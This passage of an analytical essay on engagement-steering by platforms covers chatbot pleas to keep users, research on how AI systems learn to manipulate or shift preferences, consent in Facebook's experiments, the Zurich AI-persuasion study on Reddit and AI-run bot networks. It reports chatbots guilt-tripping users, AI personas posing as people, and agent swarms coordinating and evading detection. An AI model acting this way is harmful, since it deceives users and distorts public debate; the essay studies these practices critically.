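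The responses still bear on whether manipulation must be hidden. In 250 conversations where people kept writing after a manipulative reply, they restated their wish to leave in 75.4% and responded politely in 42.8%. Someone who types "You can't stop me" knows what the chatbot is doing but keeps writing. When participants rated their feelings, curiosity and anger helped explain the extra activity, while enjoyment and guilt did not. As Klenk would expect, awareness didn't remove the effect. Susser and colleagues could answer that these people knowingly chose to be polite. They would condemn the plea only where a user really believed that the software needed her.

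In another experiment, the tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive. A company that tracked both engagement and complaints would therefore have reason to drop the pleas but not the hint, which kept people on the app longest.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

The audit can't show whether anyone at these companies wanted the chatbots to plead. The novels and online conversations used to train language models include many scenes in which one lover begs another to stay. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) explain that a system could learn to manipulate without its designers intending it, either by imitating people who manipulate or because its training rewards whatever gets clicks, approval or viewing time. They also examine four features that a definition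 of manipulation might include.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people when doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. For example, a recommender rewarded for viewing time could increase its reward by starting people on long series, because they dislike abandoning something they have already spent hours on. An incentive doesn't show that a system will manipulate people, since it may never learn to do so.

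*Intent* is meant to separate accidents from systematic behaviour. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. This doesn't require feelings or consciousness. One possible test is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts to keep its influence. If a chatbot's pleas stopped working and it moved on to hints, that would suggest it was choosing messages for their effect. But researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent or how much planning is enough.

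*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Users rarely know how a recommender works, but that can't be enough to make every recommendation covert in the relevant sense, or almost all software would be covert too. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful rough measure and gives guilt trips as a case where it misleads.

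Judging *harm* requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, and people disagree about both the comparison and what counts as worse. But if a definition of manipulation left out harm and covered every intentional influence, it would include a program that chose maths exercises to help a pupil learn.

Whether an optimiser can manipulate depends on the account of manipulation. Susser and colleagues require someone to intend to hide the influence, so a system with no such aim can't manipulate by itself. For Klenk, the company's attitude may be enough. Suppose staff test ten wordings of an alert, automatically keep whichever gets the most taps and never check whether it tells users anything useful. Nobody set out to deceive, but the company chose its method without regard to users' reasons. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests two other ways to attribute responsibility: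 treating the designer's intention as the system's, or asking whether someone could have foreseen the harm, as in negligence. In either case, the software's lack of a mind doesn't excuse the people who choose the objective and see the results.

### Changing what people like

A recommender can also benefit from changing its users' preferences, which is a separate concern from manipulation. A false alert can manipulate someone without changing her tastes, and a good teacher can change a student's tastes openly.

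Suppose a user likes documentaries, and showing them to her produces 5 points of engagement a day for a platform. Videos of people quarrelling produce 3 points a day for the first ten days, then 8 points a day once she has acquired a taste for them. Documentaries produce more engagement over ten days (50 points against 30), but the quarrels produce more over thirty (190 against 150). A system that maximises each day's engagement would keep showing her documentaries, while one that maximises the month's total would gain by changing her taste.

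Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to detect this before a platform launches a new recommender:

1. Train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it learns to estimate their preferences and how these change.
2. Simulate how the same users would change under the new recommender.
3. Compare the result with "safe shifts", meaning changes the designers are willing to trust.

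For the third step they use two reference points. One is the preferences users started with. The other is how their preferences would develop if recommendations were random, which stands in for having no recommender at all. They measure the distance from either one as

D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here xₜ is the item a user chooses at time t, uₜ represents her preferences under the new recommender, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ represents the preferences she would have had under the safe shift. E is the average over possible outcomes. If a video of a quarrel is worth 0.9 under her new preferences but would have been worth 0.2 under the safe ones, choosing it adds 0.7 to the total. A large total is a reason to investigate. Designers can also train the recommender to keep its items valuable under the safe preferences.

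They tested this on simulated users. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 by users' current preferences, compared with 5.71 for one trained only for the next choice. Judged by users' initial preferences, it scored −0.08, compared with 1.99 for the other. Adding the safeguard raised the long-term system's score on initial preferences to 6.21 but cut its engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it is nearly 30%, enough to matter to a company selling advertisements.

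The researchers built the simulation to reward changing users, so the experiment shows that the method can work when that incentive exists, but not how often real platforms change their users. The random baseline is also debatable. The Chinese viewers who began watching celebrity videos after the late-night campaign might never have done so with random recommendations, so the method could flag a change that Luo and colleagues regarded as a better match. It is best used to flag changes, with people then deciding whether they were bad.

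### Desires people would endorse

Brown objects that feeds frustrate the desires people endorse. This objection can apply even if a feed doesn't trick people or change their tastes. It rests on an idea of authenticity, which involves acting on desires you endorse and understanding what those desires are. A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents, but really wants to paint, is inauthentic because she isn't acting on the desire she endorses.

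A feed that follows behaviour can easily miss what people want, because one action can have many causes. Someone who watches a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, hated it, been caught by a flashy opening or looked away to talk to her husband. A system that records only the twelve seconds can't distinguish these cases, and may show her similar videos. Publishing the ranking formula wouldn't solve this, because the problem is the evidence the formula uses.

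Brown's argument is strongest against systems that rely on behaviour alone. X also counts "not interested" feedback, and other platforms run surveys, so they have some evidence of what users endorse. The 2020 experiment on self-control suggests that people would choose most of their use in advance. The argument is therefore better as a criticism of particular signals than as proof that recommended feeds generally estrange people from themselves.

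Brown describes how recommendations helped the BBC journalist Ellie House discover something about herself. She realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting series and playlists with that theme. But people can draw false conclusions from a feed they don't understand. In one of Brown's imagined cases, Farah, a progressive Muslim in London, sees posts aimed at conservative Muslim women because the system is responding to her neighbourhood. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative and begins to avoid her relatives. An explanation would have prevented her mistake. House, however, might have learned less if she had specified in advance everything she wanted to see.

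### From manipulation to wrongness

Calling a practice manipulative doesn't settle whether it is wrong. The full argument has four premises:

1. The platform influences users in a particular way, such as by secretly timing alerts for when they are lonely.
2. Influencing people in that way is manipulation.
3. Manipulation is wrong unless something justifies it.
4. Nothing justifies it here.

If all four premises are true, the practice is wrong. The first is a matter of fact, but outsiders often can't check it because they don't know why an alert arrived. In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about identifying when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure". Susser and colleagues had no doubt that aiming advertisements at such moments would be manipulative, but Facebook denied offering tools to do it.

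The second and third premises are in tension. A narrow definition of manipulation makes the third easier to defend, because secretly exploiting someone's weakness is hard to excuse, but it covers fewer practices. Klenk's definition covers many more, including harmless ones, so anyone who uses it needs a further argument to show which are wrong.

*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) offers two grounds for the third premise. The first, from the Kantian tradition, is that manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The second is that people usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so replacing their choices tends to reduce their welfare. This second ground is somewhat weaker for platforms, which may predict a user's behavior better than she can. But predicting what she will click on is much easier than knowing what will benefit her. Cohen (2025) rejects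 the premise as a general rule, arguing that manipulation is often morally bad but not inherently so.

Even strict critics allow exceptions to the fourth premise, such as manipulating a kidnapper to save a victim. A platform's claim that its users benefit from coming back is a poor defence of the false mention, because a company that believes its users would enjoy returning can give them a true reason to do so. It is a better defence of a streak counter on a language app, if learners want help practising and can switch the counter off.

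### No feed is neutral

Defenders of platforms often point out that something has to come first in a feed. Even chronological order favours people who post constantly, and every colour, button and default influences users to some degree. They ask how it can be wrong to choose one influence over another if influence is unavoidable.

A company has to choose some time to deliver a message, but that doesn't entitle it to choose the moment when the user is least able to resist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the analogous example of Jones, who is bound to bump into other passengers on a crowded subway car. If he uses this as cover to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes, he can't defend himself by saying that bumping was inevitable.

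The objection does defeat the claim that a feed is manipulative simply because it influences people or isn't neutral. The critic has to identify the objectionable method and should be able to name an alternative. Instead of timing the alert for when the user is lonely, the company could deliver the message when it arrives or at an hour the user has picked.

### Does disclosure cure the wrong?

If manipulation is hidden influence, telling people about it should end it. Sunstein asks how much a company would have to tell them. A government that prints graphic warnings on cigarette packets, for example, doesn't explain the psychology of disgust. Susser and colleagues answer that it doesn't need to, because smokers can roughly see why the warnings are there and how they work. But smokers would have reason to complain if they learned that alcohol companies, hoping to sell more alcohol, had bribed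 officials to print the warnings. By this standard, a platform must disclose whatever would overturn its users' reasonable assumptions, and a sentence buried in its terms of service is unlikely to count as disclosure.

Disclosure would fix some of the seven cases. An alert saying "We sent this now because you seem lonely" would probably be much less effective, and many companies would be embarrassed to send it. The false mention has no honest version, because a label admitting that nobody had mentioned the user would remove the reason to tap.

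Pressure can affect people even when they understand its purpose. Klenk describes Zaire, an expert in online marketing who sees advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children. A user can also know that a streak counter exists to bring her back and still feel bad about breaking a 200-day run. Telling her the counter's purpose gives her a reason to resist, but letting her pause the count without losing it would relieve the pressure.

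A label also informs only the person who sees it. A LinkedIn member who receives many congratulations may not know that the company prompted her contacts to write, even if it clearly labelled the notifications it sent them.

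## Consent when steering reaches people who were never asked

LinkedIn could reply that the member whose contacts congratulate her accepted its terms of service when she joined. That would settle the matter only if her acceptance was valid consent, which on most accounts has five conditions:

- **Information.** She knows what will happen and what it may do to her.
- **Competence.** She can understand and weigh this, as a young child can't.
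- **Freedom.** She can refuse without losing something she can't reasonably give up.
- **Specificity.** She agrees to this practice, and not to whatever the company later thinks of.
- **Power to withdraw.** She can change her mind, and the practice then stops.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the political philosopher Seth Lazar explains that consent makes an otherwise impermissible act permissible. Driving off in a neighbour's car is theft unless she has agreed to lend it. Consent isn't needed for an act that wrongs nobody, so a platform can change the shade of a button without asking.

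### Terms, toggles and staying on

Platforms can point to three things a user does as signs of consent. The table tests each of them.

| Condition | Accepting the terms of service | Switching on a setting | Continuing to use the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Poor: few people read the terms, which are often vague | Good, if the label describes the effect | Poor: she may not know the practice exists |
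| Competence | Unknown: anyone can tick a box, including a child | Better: a single choice is easier to understand | Unknown: staying shows nothing about understanding |
| Freedom | Weak, if her friends are all on the service | Good, if the service works either way | Weak, for the same reason |
| Specificity | Very poor: one tick covers everything | Good: one choice covers one feature | None: staying doesn't show which features she accepts |
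| Power to withdraw | Usually only by closing the account | Immediate | Only by leaving |

In *Clicking 'Accept' Is Not Informed Consent*, Klugman objects that people who disagree with a company's terms, including the ones that make them research subjects, can only close their accounts. That can be a serious loss for someone whose friends all stay.

A company can fairly answer that nobody wants to approve thousands of small changes one by one. Diners don't approve each ingredient either, but trust the restaurant to stay within their expectations. Terms of service can likewise serve as consent to practices that users would expect and that burden them little, such as an alert about a real message. They are much weaker as consent to something surprising or risky.

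A setting does best of the options in the table, but it doesn't cover every way a platform can reach a user. She can turn off her own notifications and still receive messages that the platform prompted her friends to write.

### Facebook's emotion experiment

Experiments are the hardest test of these conditions, because researchers have traditionally asked people before studying them. In January 2012, Facebook tested whether emotional posts were more engaging and whether emotions spread between users. Kramer of Facebook and Guillory and Hancock of Cornell University published the results in 2014.

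For one week, Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 people. One group saw fewer posts with positive words, and another saw fewer with negative words. Each time a user loaded her feed, each affected post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, though she could still find it on her friend's page. Each group had a comparison group whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random.

People who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words and four more negative words per ten thousand in their own posts. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. These changes are tiny, at most 0.02 standard deviations. They are also changes in word use, and someone may write less cheerfully to match her feed without feeling any worse. The effect on how much people wrote was larger. They wrote 3.3% fewer words when Facebook hid positive posts and 0.3% fewer when it hid negative ones.

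"Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks" stated that the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, to which every user agrees, "constituting informed consent for this research". Accepting a general policy is not informed or specific consent, since no user could have known from it that Facebook would filter their friends' posts by mood. Users also couldn't leave the experiment, because they didn't know they were in it.

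Cornell's review board, which approves research on people, decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on human research. But he was concerned that the data collection might not have been fully consistent with getting informed consent and letting people opt out.

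The experiment also affected friends outside the 689,003, who would not have been asked even if every participant had signed a consent form. Friends whose posts Facebook hid lost part of their audience, and other friends read the slightly altered posts that participants wrote. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) give a reason to take the second effect seriously in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, where they found that rain changed the emotional content of people's Facebook posts and of posts by their friends in cities where it was dry.

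### A message to 61 million voters

Facebook's experiment on the day of the 2010 United States congressional elections reached many more people. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, divided every adult American who opened the site that day into three groups:

- About 60 million saw a message encouraging them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked it.
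- About 611,000 saw the same message without the pictures.
- About 613,000 saw no message.

Bond and colleagues matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw a message with friends' pictures than among people who saw no message, while the version without pictures had no measurable effect. For each close friend who received the message with pictures, a user was also 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. They estimated that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and 280,000 more through close friends.

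Both estimates are uncertain. The standard error of the direct effect was 0.17 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.72. The effect per close friend was only just outside the range expected from chance alone. But if the central estimates are right, about 82% of the extra votes depended on a message sent to someone else.

Most of these voters had received a message themselves, because 98% of users were in the group that saw friends' pictures. But the average user had about ten close friends, so even someone in the group that received no message almost certainly had a close friend who did. Facebook could not keep the message from influencing people through their friends.

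National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* described the users as having "unwittingly" taken part. Many people who would object to Facebook filtering posts by mood might welcome a reminder to vote, and the message named no candidate. But a neutral message can affect a result if the people who respond to it lean one way. Bond and colleagues noted that 537 votes decided Florida, and with it the presidency, in 2000. An election's result also affects people who have never used Facebook. The company repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017, *Social influence and political mobilization*).

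### AI comments in a debating forum

From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested whether AI-written comments changed people's minds by posting them on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The researchers used dozens of accounts and checked each comment before posting it, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the accounts made more than a thousand comments and that their invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

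The researchers wrote to the forum's volunteer moderators about the experiment only after it was over, and the moderators told the forum's 3.8 million members in late April 2025. Ho (2025) reported that Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and issued formal legal demands against the researchers. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

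The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They argued that the subject was so important to society that the study was crucial "even if it meant disobeying the rules", according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. The subject's importance is a reason to study it, but not necessarily on people who had gone to a forum that promised them human opponents. The researchers could have looked for a community willing to host the study, or recruited volunteers and told them that some commenters might be software. Volunteers who knew this might have argued differently, making the results less natural. Many other studies that require consent have the same limitation.

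Facebook's users had no shared rule for the company to break, but this forum had already decided against AI comments. The researchers overrode that group decision and also failed to ask members individually. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias support public-interest experiments on platforms, but in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* they called this one unethical without hesitation.

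### Should a test need consent that a launch doesn't?

The legal scholar James Grimmelmann called for stricter rules after the Facebook emotion study and a similar one in which the dating site OkCupid tried to match people with incompatible partners. In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, Grimmelmann (2015) argues that university researchers doing the same things would typically have needed informed consent and approval from an institutional review board (IRB). He warns of "IRB laundering", in which a university hands enough of a study to a company to avoid both requirements. According to AcaWiki's summary of the article, he also objects that Facebook included minors without telling their parents and never told participants afterwards what it had done. He would extend the federal research rules to companies.

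Critics fear that this would cover too much. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* argued that if state law required consent and review for all such research, basic tests and changes in every industry could become illegal. Grimmelmann's position is easier to defend if it covers tests that deceive people or expose them to more than everyday risk, and excludes tests of things like button colours.

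The bioethicist Michelle Meyer thinks people are wrong to distrust a test of two practices more than the launch of either one, untested, for everyone. She named this tendency the "A/B illusion" in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (Meyer, 2015). *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (Meyer, 2019) reports evidence for it. Some participants read about an organisation that imposed one policy on everyone, and others read about one that randomly assigned people to one of two such policies. Participants rated the experiments as less appropriate than the policies. About 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent, compared with 0.3% of those who read about a policy, although neither organisation had asked anyone.

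Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, found an error in this analysis. Suppose half the participants give policy A five points and policy B one point, and the other half do the reverse. Each policy then averages three. If all participants rate an experiment as low as the policy they dislike, the experiment averages one, below either policy's average, even though nobody objects to experimenting itself. They tested seven of the original paper's nine scenarios and reported that correcting the error removed the aversion in those seven.

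*Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) reports five studies that asked the same people about two policies and an experiment comparing them. People often disapproved of the experiment even when they approved of both policies. This inconsistency doesn't explain every objection to an experiment.

Meyer's argument does little to justify Facebook's emotion study. It applies when a company could acceptably give either version being tested to everyone, and few people would accept a feed that permanently hid their friends' happy posts. The argument does much more to justify the Facebook test that sent some users fewer notifications for a year, since either volume would have been an ordinary product decision.

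The inconsistency can also count against companies. If people are right to want a say before a platform tries something on 1% of users, they have at least as much reason to want one before it does the same thing to everyone. A rule that covers only experiments would leave companies free to change the platform for everyone without asking, and would encourage them to launch changes without first testing their effects.

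### Why nobody can collect all the signatures

In the three-user network described earlier, half the activity that followed a prompt to user 1 came from two people nobody had prompted. User 1 can consent to being paid for posting, but she has no right to consent on her followers' behalf to a company using her to make them more active.

The company could ask the followers too, but it would be unlikely to get agreement from all of them. Users in the voting experiment had 149 friends on average. If each friend were 99% likely to agree, independently of the others, all 149 would agree only about 22% of the time. At 95%, they would all agree about once in 2,000 attempts. The friends' own friends may respond in turn, and the company can't know in advance who will. A rule that required everyone's agreement would also let one stranger stop a user from posting.

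A follower couldn't easily opt out either. To shield her from the effects of a campaign, the platform would have to hide her friends' posts or work out which ones they would have written anyway. Hiding the posts would keep out a company she didn't choose to hear from, but it would also cut her off from the friends she follows.

A follower who answers a single paid post arguably has no complaint, because people prompt each other to act all day without asking and she freely decided to answer. Similarly, a friend who posts a holiday photograph wrongs nobody, even if an app reminded her to post it. The follower has a stronger complaint if the payment was secret, because she might have ignored the post had she known. Millions of individually harmless responses can also have a large combined effect. Lazar notes that promoting or demoting one person's message may matter little to her, while the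 same decisions across a whole platform can decisively affect public debate. The people affected may then object to the company's control over the total, even if none of them can point to a reply she was wrong to write.

### What people would agree to, and who may say so

If actual consent is impossible, a company could ask what its users *would* agree to if they were informed and free. Doctors rely on something like this hypothetical consent when they treat an unconscious patient. But most users, unlike the patient, can answer for themselves, and the company profits from a particular answer. The answer also depends on what people imagine, as it did for the TikTok users who liked the idea of a month without the app on campus more than a world without it. Hypothetical consent can rule out practices that nobody has a reason to agree to, such as false alerts, but it can't settle which practice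 to choose when informed users disagree.

Collective authorisation replaces the imagined agreement with a real decision by the group. Lazar describes it as similar to consent but more institutional and "inherently collective". The members authorise someone to exercise power over them and can later withdraw that authority. Like consent, it works only if the members know what they are authorising. It must also be public. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by secret lottery and keeps no record. When a constable orders a resident to pick up rubbish, neither can show that the order carries any authority. A company that relied on a private vote of selected users would be equally unable to show its authority.

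The main difficulty with putting engagement-shaping to a vote is deciding who gets to vote. Reddit forums come closest to having a clear electorate, because each has its own members and rules, but the members may never have elected the volunteers who moderate the forum. A worldwide network has no obvious electorate, and it affects people who don't use it. A vote also overrules the minority, so a user who votes against a more insistent feed still gets one if the majority wants it. Democracies accept this for laws partly because courts and rights protect the losing side, and platforms would need similar protections.

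A representative panel is more practical. A platform could draw 500 users at random, show them what a proposed ranking did in a long test, and let them question the staff before deciding. Unlike someone clicking through a settings page, the panelists could consider what would happen if the change applied to everyone. A random sample of that size would reflect the opinion of all users to within about four percentage points.

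The panel would still have weaknesses. Serious harm can fall on a few people, such as the 13% of Allcott and colleagues' participants with the worst self-control problems. A group of that size would hold about 65 of the 500 seats, and the others could easily outvote it. The company also keeps the final say if it appoints the panel, picks its questions and may ignore its answers. In *Lecture I* (2024), Lazar makes a similar objection to Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content. The board's rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but its authority comes from Facebook's own decision to create it.

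### Justifying private power

Lazar argues that a platform governs people when it ranks what they see of each other. On this view, governing means setting, implementing and enforcing the norms of an institution or community. A platform does this from inside people's relationships. People can disobey a law about what they may do, but a feed determines what reaches them in the first place. It can do this for billions of people while adapting to each of them, and one executive can change it.

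Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual world whose software makes every forbidden act impossible. It needs no commands or punishments because nobody can disobey. But its residents could still ask what gave the designers the right to decide which acts to allow. Companies therefore have to justify their authority over users even if they never order anyone to post.

Lazar argues that governing power must be used for good ends, in the right way, and by those with the right to use it. The first requirement concerns results, such as whether a feed leaves people better off. The second calls for known rules, consistent treatment, and ways to hold the company to account and resist it. The third calls for authorisation by the people governed. Good results can't make up for failing the other two requirements, just as citizens may object to being ruled by a dictator even if he rules wisely.

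The second test leads to a duty of public explanation. A reasonably competent member of the community must be able to tell whether the platform is using its power properly. Lazar doesn't demand an explanation of every decision. Explaining the whole system is more urgent when, as with a feed, each decision matters little but their combined effect matters a great deal. A company that shapes engagement would therefore have to publish what its ranking is designed to achieve, which groups it tries to make more active, and what its tests show about everyone else.

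Publicity can defeat its own purpose because some people fish for replies once they know that replies raise a post's reach, as X found. A company might reasonably publish its objective and results but keep some details of its spam filters secret, as long as someone independent can inspect those details.

A deeper objection is that private companies make choices like these all the time. A newspaper editor chooses the front page without asking readers to vote, and most people would worry more about a government that supervised the choice than about the editor. Lazar can answer that an editor supplies readers with articles, while a social network mediates communication between people and their friends. That answer is convincing for a large network that people find hard to leave, but much less so for Netflix's autoplay, which mostly affects the person watching. Lazar also accepts that the standards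 can be permissive when little is at stake, so a company wouldn't need a public mandate for each half-percent improvement.

A company doesn't gain the right to govern its users just by explaining its decisions. If it publishes good reasons for making its least active users post more, those users can understand the reasons and still have no way to refuse. The company has to justify its plan to somebody who can reject it, such as an elected legislature, a regulator that answers to one, or a body of users whose decisions bind the company.

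### What one person's consent can license

Individual consent works well when the effects fall mostly on the person who gives it. A user can consent to break reminders, autoplay, a streak counter or a study of her own feed, if she is given a specific choice and can reverse it. Her friends may get fewer replies as a result, but she had no obligation to reply to them.

Consent can also work when a platform acts on one person through others it can name in advance. Because LinkedIn knows the date of a member's anniversary, it can ask her whether she wants it to prompt her contacts, and ask the contacts whether they want to be prompted. A video platform can ask its creators whether they want followers to send them requests for more videos.

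Individual consent is not enough when the aim is to raise the activity of whoever happens to respond, such as by paying influential users to set off unpaid replies or changing the weight of replies in everyone's feed. Paid users can consent to their own part, and they should disclose it. The decision to raise total activity needs public rules and someone outside the company with the power to overturn it. For an election-day message, even a vote of all Facebook's users would not be enough, because the result affects the whole electorate.

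## Steering by outsiders

Outsiders can't change a platform's ranking formula, so they supply the kinds of activity that raise a post's ranking. When they try to get people to watch or reply to something, the audience often can't tell who is behind the effort or how many people are taking part. Facebook's users, by contrast, could see who had sent them the election-day message.

| Method | Who acts | What it works on |
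|---|---|---|
| Paid posting | Real people, for money | The supply of posts, and followers' trust in the person posting |
| Engagement pod | Creators who agree to like and comment on each other's posts | The reactions from which a ranking model predicts further reactions |
| Coordinated accounts | A few operators behind many profiles | Counts of likes, comments and followers, which affect the ranking and make things look popular |
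| Automated personas | Software posing as people | The same counts, and conversations with individual users |
| User campaign | Real users acting together | What the recommender learns about people's tastes |

The same methods can reduce activity. If a group of users reports a post or marks it "not interested", a ranking model may learn to predict the same reaction from others and show the post less.

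Engagement pods work because a like given as a favour looks the same in the data as one given out of interest. Pod members gain only while few other people use pods, just as users of the RedQueen posting algorithm gain only while few of their rivals use it.

Paid posting can be a large operation. DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025) traces a Russia-linked network that tried to influence Moldova's 2025 election through at least 173 TikTok, 59 Facebook and 16 Instagram accounts. Russian-speaking "curators" managed the paid recruits in hierarchical groups. Between July and September, the network published 12,655 posts, or about 50 per account. The organisers prompted these posts from outside the platforms and were counting on unpaid users to spread them.

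### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a nationalist running as an independent, was polling at 3% two weeks before the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. He won the round with 23% of the vote and declared that his campaign had cost nothing.

On 4 December, Romania declassified notes from its intelligence services that described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become more active two weeks before the vote, VSquare reported. Each account used its own internet address, which made the group harder to recognise as a network. The operation also revived 797 dormant accounts. According to VSquare, activists also took part, coordinating mainly on the messaging services Telegram and Discord, and influencers spread the material for money.

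The Constitutional Court annulled the whole election on 6 December, two days before the run-off, when Romanians abroad were already voting. According to Dobrescu (2025), in *Annulment of the electoral process*, the court found that material promoting one candidate lacked the labels required by electoral law, that the campaign had misused platforms' algorithms, and that the declared budget of zero contradicted the intelligence notes. Russian interference was not the formal ground for the annulment, as President Nicușor Dan said in November 2026. Hours later, according to Elbers (2026), in *2024*, he added that Moscow had still tried to manipulate the election.

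It remains unclear who paid for the campaign. Investigators alleged undeclared endorsements worth more than €1 million, according to OCCRP's *EU to Investigate TikTok Over Romania's Cancelled Presidential Elections*. Prosecutors charged one alleged sponsor, Bogdan Peșchir, with 265 counts of voter bribery totalling $879,000. Another case concerns money that the National Liberal Party spent on its own candidate, Nicolae Ciucă, but that ended up promoting Georgescu. That case was still open in December 2026, according to Neag and Cristea's *Doi ani de la alegerile anulate* (2026).

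The evidence about fake accounts has also shifted. On 7 December 2024, TikTok told the European Commission that it had neither found nor been shown evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts linked to Georgescu's campaign. *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), a US House Judiciary Committee staff report hostile to European regulation, quotes this denial and argues that another Romanian party, the Liberals, had funded the supposed Russian campaign. But that funding would not explain the fake accounts. According to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026), TikTok later reported a network of 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, that had posted comments promoting Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR. TikTok dated this activity to December, so it is unclear how much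 took place before the vote, and the seller's identity does not show who the customer was.

Romania's prosecutor general gave a different account in September 2025, alleging that about 20,000 automated TikTok accounts became active one day before the vote and posted more than two million comments (Marica, 2025, *Case involving ex-presidential candidate Călin Georgescu*). There is good evidence that fake accounts promoted Georgescu, but not of who directed them or how many votes they changed. On the second anniversary of the annulment, Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărțit România în tabere total opuse* (2026) noted that Romania still had no comprehensive official explanation of who had intervened, how, and on what scale.

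The presidency conceded in November 2026 that the court had relied on incomplete evidence, but said that later checks had confirmed it. It also argued that the court did not need to measure the campaign's effect, because the jump from 3% to 23% made the distortion evident (Rachieru, 2026, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*). The jump shows that the polls failed to predict the result, but not why. Albert (2024), in *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, discusses a test by the campaign group Global Witness in which TikTok's feed favoured Georgescu, but leaves open whether malign actors or ordinary users were responsible.

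Those two causes are hard to separate. If fake comments moved a video up the feed and a real supporter then shared it, her share was sincere but also resulted from the deception. TikTok could try to estimate how far the videos would have spread without the fake engagement, but outsiders lack the data.

The court had only days to decide, and proving how many votes had shifted would have taken far longer, if it was possible at all. But the annulment cancelled the votes of people who had never seen the material. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) called the decision extreme and deeply concerning, and noted that the same court had declined to annul the first round four days earlier. Romania barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun, which Dan won.

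The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024. They cover TikTok's policies on political advertising and paid political content, and the risk that coordinated or automated accounts will exploit its recommender, according to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024). In October 2026, the Commission was still asking TikTok for large amounts of evidence. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reports that TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

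### Groups of accounts run by AI

The Moldovan network needed recruits and supervisors. Language models can write varied comments and answer replies cheaply, so one operator could run many personas that appear unrelated.

Researchers have already observed simple versions. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts. Some accounts revealed the network by accidentally posting the chatbot's stock refusals, so a more careful operator might have escaped notice. In the Zurich experiment on Reddit, people still checked the comments written by AI personas.

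In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network in which some AI agents had the job of promoting a campaign. Just telling these agents which others shared their goal produced almost as much coordination as letting them discuss strategy and vote on it. The audience was simulated too, so the experiment can't show how real people would react.

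*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) forecasts groups of AI personas that keep their identities and memories over time, adapt to people's reactions and create a false impression of wide agreement. Each of these abilities already exists separately, but it is uncertain how well such a group would evade detection and whether it would change many minds. The Romanian court's ruling mentioned artificial intelligence, but it doesn't settle this, because automated accounts can post millions of comments without a language model.

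### Rules and campaigns from inside a community

Users also steer each other openly, sometimes with good results. *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms in 2,190 online science discussions* (Matias, 2019) reports an experiment on Reddit's science forum, which had 13 million subscribers. Randomly selected discussions carried a notice of the forum's rules. In those discussions, newcomers were more than 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules, and their participation was 70% higher on average.

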